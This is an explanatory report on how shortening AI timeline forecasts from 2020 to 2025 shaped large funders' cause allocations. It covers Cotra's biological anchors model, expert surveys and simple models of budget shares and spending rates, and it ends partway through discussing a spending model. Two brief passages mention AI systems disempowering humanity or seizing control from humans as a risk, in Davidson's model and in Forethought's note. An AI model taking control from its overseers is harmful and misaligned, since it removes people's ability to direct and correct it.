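# How shorter AI timeline forecasts changed large funders' spending across causes, 2020 to 2025

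## The funders, their money and what they were dividing

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability, usually given as a probability for each year. The level that matters most to philanthropists is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Between 2020 and 2025, the forecast date of its arrival moved earlier by a decade or more. During those years, a few large donors had to decide how much of their money to spend on reducing the risks of AI. The largest of them also funded malaria prevention, vaccine research and campaigns against battery cages.

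When a donor with a limited sum chooses between causes, the expected date of transformative AI affects some grants much more than others. Nets that protect children from malaria do most of their good within a few years of purchase, whether transformative AI is ten years away or fifty. The value of a grant to train AI safety researchers depends far more on the date. Suppose a doctorate takes five years and the graduate needs another five before the work affects how companies build AI. If transformative AI is forty years away, the research has decades to make a difference, and the donor could also wait and give later with better knowledge. If it is eight years away, the grant comes too late to help much, and funding people already working on the problem becomes urgent. A shorter timeline therefore changes which AI grants look good as well as how good AI looks beside malaria, and it doesn't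 automatically mean that the donor should spend more on AI.

### The funders

Most of the money in this history comes from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. Tuna left the *Wall Street Journal* in 2011 to work on giving their fortune away. They write in their founders' letter, *Our Story*, that they set up their foundation, Good Ventures, that year to give away the vast majority of their wealth. In late 2025 Forbes India put their giving to date at more than $4 billion, and reported that Moskovitz still had about $11 billion and Good Ventures held roughly $10 billion more. Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, puts their giving higher, at more than $5 billion, in *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*.

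Good Ventures has no staff. Open Philanthropy does the research and looks for grants. It began as a project inside the charity evaluator GiveWell, became independent in 2017 and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) that the organisation "recommends grants; we're not a foundation", and that it does not ultimately control Moskovitz and Tuna's money. In practice the couple defer to the staff a good deal, but their involvement has varied. Berger noted that it had recently risen, so that some decisions staff would once have made alone now also reflected the donors' views. The grant record therefore reflects the donors' beliefs about AI as well as the staff's.

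Open Philanthropy recommended roughly $400 million in grants in 2021 and more than $650 million in 2022 (Berger, 2023, *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*), and more than $750 million in 2023. Much of the fortune behind these grants was in Meta shares, so the amount available could change sharply from year to year for reasons unrelated to anyone's view of AI.

The couple's interest in AI also predates the shift in forecasts, so shorter timelines did not create Open Philanthropy's concern with AI, whatever they did to its budget. Forbes India traces the interest to a $1 million donation about a decade earlier to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. In 2017 the couple gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit through their foundation, and in 2021 Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, a rival AI company that also stresses safety. By November 2025 that stake was worth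 an estimated $500 million. The couple had moved it into a non-profit vehicle earlier that year, partly to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

The second funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), works differently. It describes itself as a "virtual fund", meaning that it collects and evaluates applications and donors then pay the grants. Its main donor is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, and it started in 2019 with about $2 million that originally came from him. For each round, the funders agree on six "recommenders", who read the applications and enter their judgements into a simulation program. An algorithm called the S-process then combines the value that each recommender places on every extra dollar for each applicant. *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations* states that donors "always have final say", so they can overrule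 the result.

By early 2026 the fund had organised about $152 million in gifts and grants since its start, according to a copy of its homepage on the Longterm Wiki, a reference site. That is less than a quarter of what Open Philanthropy recommended in 2022 alone. The fund is a useful comparison because its remit is the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life. It doesn't fund causes such as malaria nets, so no fixed share for global health can limit its AI spending. Its remit is still wider than AI, and in the last round of 2019 the largest grant, $160,000, went to an institute for research on longevity.

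The FTX Future Fund lasted nine months. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, supplied most of its money. At its launch in February 2022, the fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle deploy up to $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Its interests included the safe development of AI, the prevention of engineered pandemics, economic growth and relations between great powers, and it wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The fund closed when FTX collapsed in November 2022. It had made around $100 million in grants, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Effective altruism is the attempt to use evidence and argument to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and all three funders have ties to it. The FTX Future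 Fund also mattered because Open Philanthropy had been planning on the assumption that it would keep growing.

### Two portfolios and a bar

Open Philanthropy divides its work into two portfolios. The global health and wellbeing portfolio covers health and poverty in poor countries, farm animals, scientific research, and economic policy such as housing reform. The catastrophic risks portfolio covers AI, pandemics, and training and recruiting people to work on these risks. Until 2023 the second portfolio was called "Longtermism", after the view that the effects of present actions on far-future generations matter enormously. Berger explained that AI and pandemics aren't only long-term issues and could threaten many people alive now. The new name fits short timelines better, because if dangerous AI might arrive within a couple of decades, a donor can care about it without holding any view on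 how much future generations matter.

The same three criteria determine which causes enter either portfolio. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how badly. Neglectedness is how little attention it gets from others, especially other philanthropists, relative to its size. Tractability is whether a funder can find clear ways to make progress. AI timelines affect all three, sometimes in opposite directions. The advances that shorten forecasts also attract journalists, legislators and sometimes other donors, which makes the problem more tractable but less neglected.

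Once Open Philanthropy has chosen a cause, each grant must clear a funding bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness the funder will accept. For global health and wellbeing, Berger says every dollar spent should create as much value as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. This comparison assumes a logarithmic utility function, in which equal percentage gains in income are worth the same to everybody. An extra $2,000 is a 4% gain for a person living on $50,000 a year, and so is an extra $20 for a person living on $500. Giving $1 to the poorer person would therefore reach about a twentieth of the bar, so a programme must do about 20 times as much good per dollar as giving cash to people that poor before Open Philanthropy will fund it.

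Berger's rough translation of the bar into health terms is about $50 for each extra year of healthy life, so a malaria programme that spends $80 to add such a year would fail. Open Philanthropy had made the bar roughly twice as strict after its assets fell in 2022. The same programme would have passed under the earlier limit of around $100.

The catastrophic risks portfolio has its own bar, but Berger attaches no such number to it, and it's hard to see how he could, since nobody can count the healthy years that come from a fellowship in AI policy. In the organisation's early years, staff asked looser questions, such as whether a grant was reasonably likely to strengthen an important part of the community working on the problem. The two bars therefore share no unit, so even if shorter timelines made AI grants look twice as valuable, staff couldn't use the bars to show that those grants were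 now better than bed nets and should get their money.

### Why the money sits in separate pots

The lack of a common scale is deliberate. Open Philanthropy practises worldview diversification, which means dividing money among several sets of moral and empirical beliefs instead of giving all of it to the one that looks best. Each set's share is called its worldview budget. Holden Karnofsky, the organisation's co-founder and former chief executive, explained the reasoning in 2016, and it still guides the organisation.

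The main example in Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) compares a leading malaria charity with campaigns that press companies to stop keeping hens in cages. By GiveWell's estimate, the charity prevented the loss of a year of human life for about $100. The campaigns spared more than 200 hens from cages for every dollar, which Karnofsky converted to about one cent per year of hen life. If a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If it matters a hundredth as much, they do 100 times as much good, and if hens don't matter at all, they do none. One option is far better on almost any assumption about how much hens matter, but further study of hens or malaria is unlikely to settle which assumption is right. A funder that measured both causes on a single scale would therefore tend to give its entire fortune to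 one of them because of a contestable number.

Karnofsky also argued from diminishing returns, which apply even for a donor who is happy to compare everything. Suppose one of ten worldviews offers five times as much good as each of the others, and giving any of them ten times as much money only doubles the good it does. Putting everything into the best one yields 10 units of good, while spreading the money evenly yields 14, five from the best and one from each of the rest. Karnofsky acknowledged that the result depends heavily on those inputs. If one worldview pointed to opportunities that were orders of magnitude better, diminishing returns would probably not justify funding the others. He also guessed at the time that a field like AI risk could take tens of millions of dollars a year before returns fell steeply. The growth of AI might be expected to change both the gap between causes and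 the amount a field can absorb.

The organisation's own documents are less clear about what happens when beliefs do change, and they conflict. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, its current statement of the policy, lists flexibility as a benefit, because a funder with staff and knowledge in several fields can redirect money quickly if new evidence favours one of them. But in a January 2018 update on its budgeting, Open Philanthropy expected to keep budgets fairly stable from year to year, to avoid revising the division between causes too often, and to spread major changes over several years, especially when a cause was going to lose money. There were decent reasons for this, since specialist staff can't plan around an unstable budget and grantees come to rely on support, but smoothing every change also slows the justified ones.

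### The starting position

According to Berger's figures, roughly 70% of all the funding Open Philanthropy had given through 2022 went to global health and wellbeing, and 30% went to longtermist causes. The 30% includes pandemic preparedness and effective altruism community building, so AI received less than that.

In its 2018 update, Open Philanthropy thought it would probably recommend at least half of all available capital for longtermist work and about 10% for "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations. The 30% that went to longtermist work looks low next to that plan, but the 2018 figure covered capital to be spent over decades, while the 70/30 split covers money already given. A funder could plan to give most of its fortune to one side and still start slowly there. Berger attributes the slow start mostly to the limited number and size of opportunities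 for productive longtermist grantmaking. If he is right, the plan allowed for more AI spending well before 2022, but the field lacked absorptive capacity, the amount of money it could use well with the people and organisations it had.

It is hard to tell how much of the later rise in AI spending the shorter forecasts explain, because other factors affected spending while timelines shortened. Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half in 2022 and then recovered about half of the loss, the Future Fund shut down, and Open Philanthropy had too few grantmakers working on catastrophic risks. Some of these factors pushed AI's share up and others held it down, so a rise in spending that coincides with a change in forecasts is weak evidence that one caused the other.

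The other question is whether the commitment to several worldviews delayed the response. If it did, we should find good AI grants that went unfunded while global health kept a share fixed in advance. If the limit was instead a shortage of staff and fundable proposals, AI money would have gone unspent however the portfolios were split, and a funder with no such split, such as Tallinn, would have had much the same problem.

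## How the forecasts moved between 2020 and 2025

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, produced the best-known AI forecast of the period. She worked on it from about May 2019 to July 2020 and posted it that September as *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020). She asked readers not to share its graphs widely, because the draft might contain errors and its conclusions didn't yet reflect the organisation's "institutional view". The draft was more than 200 pages long, and much of the later argument about timelines started from it, as did Cotra's own change of mind two years later.

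### The biological anchors model of 2020

Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that would raise world economic growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30% if people used it wherever it was profitable. Nobody can observe progress towards such AI directly, so she asked in which year an AI project could first afford enough computation to train it. Training adjusts an AI model to fit data, and engineers can count the arithmetic operations this takes. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train.

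The hard part was estimating how many operations a transformative system would need. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing it, which is why the method is known as "biological anchors". The answer depends on what counts as the brain's training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, sets out her estimates in a 2022 guide to the report. One brain performs very roughly 10²⁷ operations between birth and age 32. She raised that to 10²⁸, partly because engineered things are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. If the training includes every nervous system since the first neurons evolved, the total is about 10⁴¹.

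Cotra put most of her weight on estimates between these extremes. They assume that the system needs about as much computation per second of experience as a brain does, but leave open how many seconds of experience it needs. That depends heavily on the "effective horizon length", meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the system has made it better or worse. The horizon is one sentence for a model that answers true-or-false questions about a sentence, and might be months for a model that learns to run research projects. Cotra considered horizons from one second to about 32 years and named horizon length as the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

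| What sets the computation required | Central estimate (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human life up to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-like network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Brain-like network with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-like network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-like network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
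| All evolution since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | none | 10% |

The weights combine these rival guesses into one probability distribution for R, the number of operations required with 2020 algorithms. Cotra then assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025. She capped each trend. For example, spending could never exceed 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

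A project can afford to train the system in year Y if

R ≤ A(Y) × C(Y) × S(Y)

where A is the efficiency of algorithms relative to 2020, C is the number of operations a dollar buys and S is the number of dollars spent on the largest run. The probability for year Y is the share of the distribution of R that lies below the right-hand side. At the rates Cotra assumed for the years after 2025, the right-hand side grows about 2.5-fold a year, so it gains a factor of ten roughly every two and a half years. The central estimates for the shortest and longest horizons differ by a factor of 100,000, which is therefore worth about 13 years.

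The result was a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision. She thought the model overstated the chances for early years, since regulation or some other bottleneck might cause delays, and understated them for late years, when researchers would probably have found other routes. The dates also refer to when a project could afford the training, and someone would still have to do it.

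### What Cotra changed in 2022

In August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Cotra published new forecasts for transformative AI. Since 2020, her median had moved from about 2050 to about 2040, and her probability that it would arrive by 2036 had risen from 15% to 35%. In 2016, her Open Philanthropy colleague Karnofsky had argued that the probability by 2036 was above 10%, according to Open Philanthropy's list of its staff's writings on AI.

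The most important change was in what Cotra thought AI would have to do. In 2020 she pictured a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon help build the more general one. For example, if human researchers needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that sped up their field tenfold would cut that to one year.

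This lower requirement changed two inputs, model size and horizon length. Programmers find out quickly whether their code works, so a model can learn much of AI research from short tasks. Cotra had also assumed that a transformative system would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which would probably require long and expensive training. She now expected that ability to come later, after less efficient systems had sped up research. She therefore gave significant weight to the possibility that it would be enough to enlarge models like GPT-3 to about the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second. Her earlier short-horizon estimate had used an average of 32 seconds.

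Other changes were more mechanical. Cotra found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had estimated. At the growth rates in her model, that correction alone shortens the forecast by about two and a half years. She also expected investment to respond to AI's commercial success, whereas the 2020 model had used a fixed trend. Some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters predicted, but she ranked this low among her reasons. Most of the ten-year shift came from rethinking which abilities matter, which a donor who watched only new AI products would have missed.

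That leaves more room for social influence than a shift driven by measurements would, and Cotra acknowledged this. For two years people around her had told her that her timelines were too long, and hardly anyone had told her that they were too short, although most economists and machine-learning researchers would probably have said so. But Hobbhahn (2022) also reworked the model, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, using different inputs, and reached a median of 2036 for the year when enough computation would be available, with a 25% chance that it would come after 2052.

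### Davidson's model and the speed of the change

In January 2023, Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson published *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, which extended her model to estimate how quickly AI would go from automating some cognitive tasks to automating all of them. The period starts when AI could readily automate 20% of these tasks, weighted by their economic value, and ends when it could automate 100%. "Readily" means that employers could make the switch profitably within a year. Automating the first 20% would be worth about $10 trillion a year to the world economy.

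The full report, which Open Philanthropy published, estimates how much more "effective compute" is needed and how fast it will grow. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that 10,000 times as much is needed, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible. In a simple version of the model where people do all the research, effective compute grows about threefold a year and reaches that level in eight years. Adding more realistic bottlenecks raises the estimate to about 12 years, and having AI do part of the research that improves AI then lowers it to about five. When Davidson ran the model many times with different inputs to reflect his uncertainty, the median fell to about three years. One run in ten took less than ten months, and one in ten took more than 12 years.

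The same feedback shortens the timeline. With Cotra's distribution for the computation required, Davidson's model has a median of 2043 for AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks, compared with 2053 in Cotra's original model. Davidson's model also allows for larger budgets and for running huge numbers of copies of a weaker AI to make up for its limitations. It leaves out delays between developing a system and using it. Davidson expected those delays to be long in the wider economy, and gave about a 15% chance that AI would become able to disempower humanity while it was still adding less than $3 trillion a year to output. A funder who waited for obvious economic effects before acting could therefore have very little time left.

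Davidson's report appeared two months after ChatGPT, but he had probably worked out most of the argument before ChatGPT's release. Open Philanthropy's research projects of this kind usually took more than a year, including a slow round of outside review.

### AI researchers moved later

The wider research community barely changed its view before ChatGPT. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The median estimate was 2059, or 2060 after later corrections to the data, compared with 2061 in 2016. Respondents were told to consider what would be feasible, regardless of adoption, and to assume that science continued without major disruption. Of about 4,271 researchers contacted, 738 (17%) replied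 between June and August 2022, at about the time of Cotra's update.

A survey from late 2019 also showed little change. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported its median as 2060, for a slightly different definition. Among the few respondents who had also taken part in 2016, the median moved from 2062 to 2076, although a change of that size could be chance in so small a group.

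The forecasts shifted in the next survey, in autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of 2047 among 2,778 researchers, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Grace, Stewart and colleagues recruited from six publication venues instead of two, but found that this made no notable difference to the answers. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two widely publicised open letters about AI safety had come out between the two surveys.

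The change in the forecast dates is more reliable than the dates themselves, which depend heavily on how the question was worded. Half the respondents gave the probability that machines would reach the milestone within a set number of years, and their combined median was 34 years away. The other half named the year by which they would give it a set probability, and theirs was 17 years away. A separate group answered a similar-sounding question about automating every occupation, and their median was 2116. AI Impacts used the same wording in both years, so the drop is still meaningful. The drop was much smaller for concrete tasks. Across 32 specific abilities, such as folding laundry, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later.

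### Metaculus, task lengths and AI 2027

After 2022 the public debate relied more on forecasts that people could update at any time. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is a running question on Metaculus, a website that aggregates volunteers' predictions. To meet its conditions, one unified system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try to expose it as a machine. It must also answer expert questions, write programs and assemble a complicated model car. An AI that had taken over most office work and scientific research would therefore not qualify if it could not assemble the car. The betting site Manifold uses the same conditions for its own version of the question.

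The Metaculus median was April 2030 in an undated reading, when about 1,500 people had taken part. By late October 2025, with about 1,800 participants, the median was June 2033, and half of the probability lay between October 2028 and June 2045. The median had therefore moved around three years later between the two readings, so the forecasts did not shorten steadily.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced a different kind of evidence in March 2025. Its researchers time skilled people on software tasks, run AI models on the same tasks, and find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. They found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) includes a METR chart in which it rises from a few seconds of human work for GPT-2 to hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

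To turn a trend like this into a timeline, forecasters have to decide what task length is enough. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, estimates that AI research might speed up substantially once AI can complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability. If task length doubled every 170 days, that point was four years away. This is between eight and nine doublings, or a nearly 400-fold increase, which implies a starting length of about 25 minutes. Redwood was not very confident in the extrapolation, since growth in computing power might slow down before then and the trend might steepen. METR's tasks are also a narrow sample of human work, and by early 2026 models were succeeding at so many of them that METR was struggling to continue the series.

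*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which an AI company automates its own research during 2027 and superhuman AI follows within months. The title misled many readers about what its authors expected. Co-author Eli Lifland's median forecast in 2025 was around 2031, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. By that November, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast was around 2030, somewhat later than it had been when the scenario came out. Participants in a survey about AI progress in 2025 had a similar median of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

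### The forecasts side by side

The table lists these medians by date. The definitions differ so much that only rows with the same target and forecaster show clearly how forecasts changed.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Target | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| Late 2019 | AI researchers, in Zhang and colleagues | Machines can do almost every human task | 2060 |
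| September 2020 | Cotra | Affordable computation for transformative AI | about 2050 |
| June–August 2022 | AI researchers, in AI Impacts | Same as 2016 | 2060 |
| August 2022 | Cotra | Transformative AI | about 2040 |
| 2022 | Hobbhahn | Affordable computation for transformative AI | 2036 |
| January 2023 | Davidson's model | AI can do essentially all cognitive tasks | 2043 |
| Autumn 2023 | AI researchers, in Grace and colleagues | Same as 2016 | 2047 |
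| 2025 | Lifland | Artificial general intelligence | about 2031 |
| October 2025 | Metaculus | Turing test, expert questions, programming and robotics | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | Metaculus, in a copy on the Longterm Wiki | Same as October 2025 | September 2032 |

Before ChatGPT's release, the large shifts toward shorter timelines came from a few people who studied timelines for a living, several of whom worked for Open Philanthropy or close to it. Forecasts from thousands of AI researchers also shortened within a year of the release. If forecasts drove Open Philanthropy's spending on AI, its staff had a reason to plan for more of it by the middle of 2022, before the public noticed. From 2023 on, shorter forecasts coincided with intense public and political interest in AI, so it is much harder to tell which of them changed the spending.

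The forecasts of 2020 now look too slow, mostly because they underestimated algorithmic progress. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, reviewed Cotra's model in 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on his blog *Astral Codex Ten*. He found her figures for spending and hardware prices roughly right, but algorithms had improved about threefold a year, where she had assumed about 30%. Cotra had written that she spent the least time on this part of the model. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, and then assumed slower progress for a transformative system.

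Including growth in computing power, effective compute rose 10.7-fold a year, compared with the roughly 3.6-fold that Cotra and Davidson had expected. When John Crox put such figures into Davidson's model in 2025, it gave a median of 2030. The choice among anchors, which had drawn most of the criticism, made little difference. Alexander reports that using only the human brain anchor, with a horizon of hours to days, leaves the 2020 result almost unchanged.

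In 2026 Alexander wrote that serious forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Opinion has since shifted towards the early end of that range. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes a switch from expecting progress in 2026 to be slightly slower than in 2025 to expecting it to be clearly faster. Later that year, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) stated that many experts now thought transformative AI might arrive within the next few years. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking had also shifted towards earlier dates, citing AI companies' growing revenue, the rise of AI agents that write software, and personal experience with the tools.

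### Disagreement inside one funder

Open Philanthropy never adopted a single timeline, and in October 2024 it wrote that it had no institutional view on AI and that its staff often disagreed. Cotra's own timeline kept getting shorter. By 2025 she gave about a 25% chance of reaching a milestone somewhat weaker than transformative AI by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032. Her 2020 model had given transformative AI about a 5% and 10% chance by those dates.

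Berger came to short timelines much later. In his March 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving, he wrote that over the past year he had been struck by how much more accurate people with short timelines had been than he was. He had spent most of his time at the organisation on global health and wellbeing, and at first he doubted that work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. At the start of each of the last few years, he had on some level expected AI progress to slow down, but it had not. He now regards continued fast progress as the default, though he adds that extrapolating like this can also feed a bubble.

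Some results support his view that cautious forecasters fell behind. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of those problems.

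The survey about progress in 2025 was less favourable to short timelines. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as people who expected it later. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two findings are compatible, because Berger had been expecting a slowdown, and someone can expect benchmark scores to keep rising quickly but doubt that this will soon lead to automated research. Accurate predictions about the next year are therefore only modest evidence about the decade in which transformative AI will arrive.

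These differences matched the division of labour. Cotra later became a senior programme officer, and colleagues such as Luke Muehlhauser and Claire Zabel had worked on AI risk for years before Berger changed his expectations. Karnofsky, who had taken an early date seriously since 2016, left in 2024, and Berger became sole chief executive. AI staff could therefore propose grants based on shorter forecasts well before Berger, who oversaw both portfolios, accepted those forecasts.

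## How a shorter forecast should change a budget

A funder that accepts a shorter AI timeline has four things to reconsider: AI's share of the money, how fast to spend the whole fund, which work to support within AI, and how much good other causes can still do if AI arrives soon. These considerations don't always all favor more money for AI. A funder might double its yearly AI grants without changing AI's share, because it had decided to spend everything twice as fast.

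### AI's share of the money

A rough calculation shows how the greater urgency of AI work combines with the shorter time it has to pay off. Suppose that AI has the same chance of arriving every year, that a project needs L years before it is any use, and that its results then stay relevant for 15 years. The project matters only if AI arrives during those 15 years. If the median arrival date is M years away, the chance of that is

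2^(−L/M) − 2^(−(L+15)/M)

The first term is the chance that AI has not arrived by the time the project is ready. The second term removes the cases where AI still has not arrived by the time the results are out of date.

| Years before the work is useful | Median 30 years away | Median 10 years away | Median 5 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 56% | 66% |
| 10 | 23% | 32% | 22% |
| 20 | 18% | 16% | 5% |

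When the median forecast moves from 30 years to 10, a two-year project becomes twice as likely to matter. A doctorate that takes ten years to influence anyone becomes slightly more likely to matter, but loses that gain if the median drops to five, while a twenty-year effort only becomes less likely to matter. Even the two-year project's chance of mattering falls back to 50% if the median drops to two years. The inputs are invented, but any work that takes time to have an effect will lose value once the timeline gets short enough.

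Other considerations also favor both shorter and longer timelines. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research group Forethought, compares worlds where AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 world, fewer people are working on the problem and the risk that AI systems seize control from humans is higher, so each contribution may count for more. In the later worlds, donors have had longer to build up money, staff and understanding. Forethought adds that preventing a takeover is worth more if the world that survives is a good one. Two of its contributors guessed that the surviving world would be 29% and 54% better in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and 93% and 58% better than in the 2045 one.

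On those guesses, a donor who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would have to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately might manage this. It doubts funders can, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in so little time. Moving a forecast from 2045 to 2035 could therefore make AI grants look better, but moving it again to 2027 could make them look worse. I would not rely on the numbers, and neither does Forethought, which warns that the same exercise on another day could easily have favoured the shortest timelines.

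Whatever the new value of AI work is, the funder then has to turn it into a share. Assume that the good done by each cause is its weight, w, multiplied by the logarithm of the money it gets, x. With logarithmic returns, every doubling of a cause's budget adds the same amount of good, and one more dollar adds w/x. If that figure were higher for AI than for malaria, the funder could do more good by moving a dollar from malaria to AI, so under the best division it is equal everywhere. Each cause's money is then proportional to its weight:

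AI's share = AI's weight ÷ the sum of all the weights

A hypothetical funder gives 20% of its budget to AI, 10% to other long-term causes such as pandemic prevention, and 70% to global health. New forecasts double AI's weight from 20 to 40 and leave the other weights unchanged. If money can move freely between causes, AI's share of the budget rises to 40/120, or about 33%. If the funder has fixed long-term spending at 30% of the budget, AI gets 40/50 of that portion, or 24% of the budget.

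| Cause | Before | After, money moves freely | After, long-term bucket fixed at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 20% | 33% | 24% |
| Other long-term causes | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| Global health | 70% | 58% | 70% |

The fixed bucket removes most of the increase in AI's share, which rises to 24% instead of 33%. For a funder that gives $750 million a year, that difference is about $70 million. The fixed bucket also takes the whole increase from pandemic prevention, which loses 40% of its budget, whereas free movement would take a sixth from every other cause. That is an odd result if advances in AI also make engineered pandemics more likely. If the weights of AI and pandemic prevention both doubled, free movement would raise their combined share from 30% to 46%, while the fixed bucket would leave every budget unchanged.

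How much a budget should change depends on how fast returns diminish. Karnofsky guessed that in fields like AI risk, ten times the money does about twice the good. If that holds in every cause, returns at large budgets diminish more slowly than under the logarithmic rule, and a change in weights should move more money. Doubling AI's weight would then raise its share to 40% if money can move freely between causes, but still only to 25% if it must stay inside the fixed bucket.

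A smooth curve may not describe the returns to grants accurately. Open Philanthropy began reviewing the split at the end of 2022, and in explaining that review, Berger argued that global health grants cluster close to the funding bar, while catastrophic risk grants are spread out, some far above it and some far below. A small rise in the bar would then remove many health grants and few AI grants. A fall in the total budget cuts every cause by the same percentage under the logarithmic rule, but with Berger's distribution it cuts global health more, so AI's share rises even if forecasts don't change.

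### The speed of spending

Funders in every cause must decide how fast to spend, and the question has a simple answer under these assumptions. A fund of size W earns a return r. Spending c in a year does log(c) of good that year. The funder discounts later good at a rate d, perhaps because some other catastrophe might intervene. Each year there is also a constant chance h that AI arrives, after which giving achieves nothing.

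A dollar spent today adds 1/c(0) of good, where c(0) is today's spending. Invested for t years, the same dollar grows to e^(rt) dollars, but the good it then does counts for only e^(−(d+h)t) as much, because of the discount and because AI may already have arrived. Under the best plan, the funder can't gain by shifting a dollar between dates, so

1/c(0) = e^(rt) × e^(−(d+h)t) ÷ c(t)

Spending must therefore change at a rate of r − d − h a year. The plan also has to use up the fund exactly. In today's money, total spending under this plan comes to c(0)/(d+h), and setting that equal to W gives

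c(0) = (d + h) × W

If a funder has logarithmic utility, its best spending rate is the discount rate plus the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives. The investment return doesn't affect this rate, because a higher return makes waiting more attractive but also makes the funder richer, and the two effects cancel.

The yearly chance used in the rule is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the number of years until the forecast's median date. A median 30 years away means about 2.3% a year, and one 10 years away means about 6.9%. With a 2% discount rate, cutting the median from 30 years to 10 raises the best spending rate from about 4.3% to 8.9%. A $10 billion fund would then spend about $890 million in the first year instead of $430 million. If investments return 5%, the fund would grow slowly at the lower rate and shrink by almost 4% a year at the higher one.

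Several of these assumptions are doubtful. Forecasters don't usually give AI the same chance of arriving every year, money left over when AI arrives may still be useful, and a funder can't always find twice as many good grants. The rule also treats the good done in each year as independent of the good done in other years. That fits malaria nets fairly well but fits AI safety badly, because the value of safety work depends on the total research and influence built up by the day AI arrives.

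*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a toy model in which donors must buy an unknown amount of safety research before AI arrives, or everyone dies. If they succeed, they keep the remaining money, which is valued at the logarithm of its amount. With a median arrival date around 2050, optimal spending peaks at about 3% of the fund a year. With a median ten years away, it is 5% a year in the first decade, and with a median a century away, it is zero for the first 50 years. These rates are low largely because leftover money has value. In an earlier version of the model, where leftover money had no value, optimal spending was much higher, and under some conditions it meant using the entire budget at a certain point.

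Cook and Corlouer reached much higher spending rates with a more detailed model, published in October 2022 as *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. In their model, donors buy research and influence over AI developers, and either can lose value over time. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so early spending achieves little, the next portion achieves a lot, and anything after that adds little. The table shows the model's best average yearly spending for 2022 to 2030, as a share of all money committed to AI safety.

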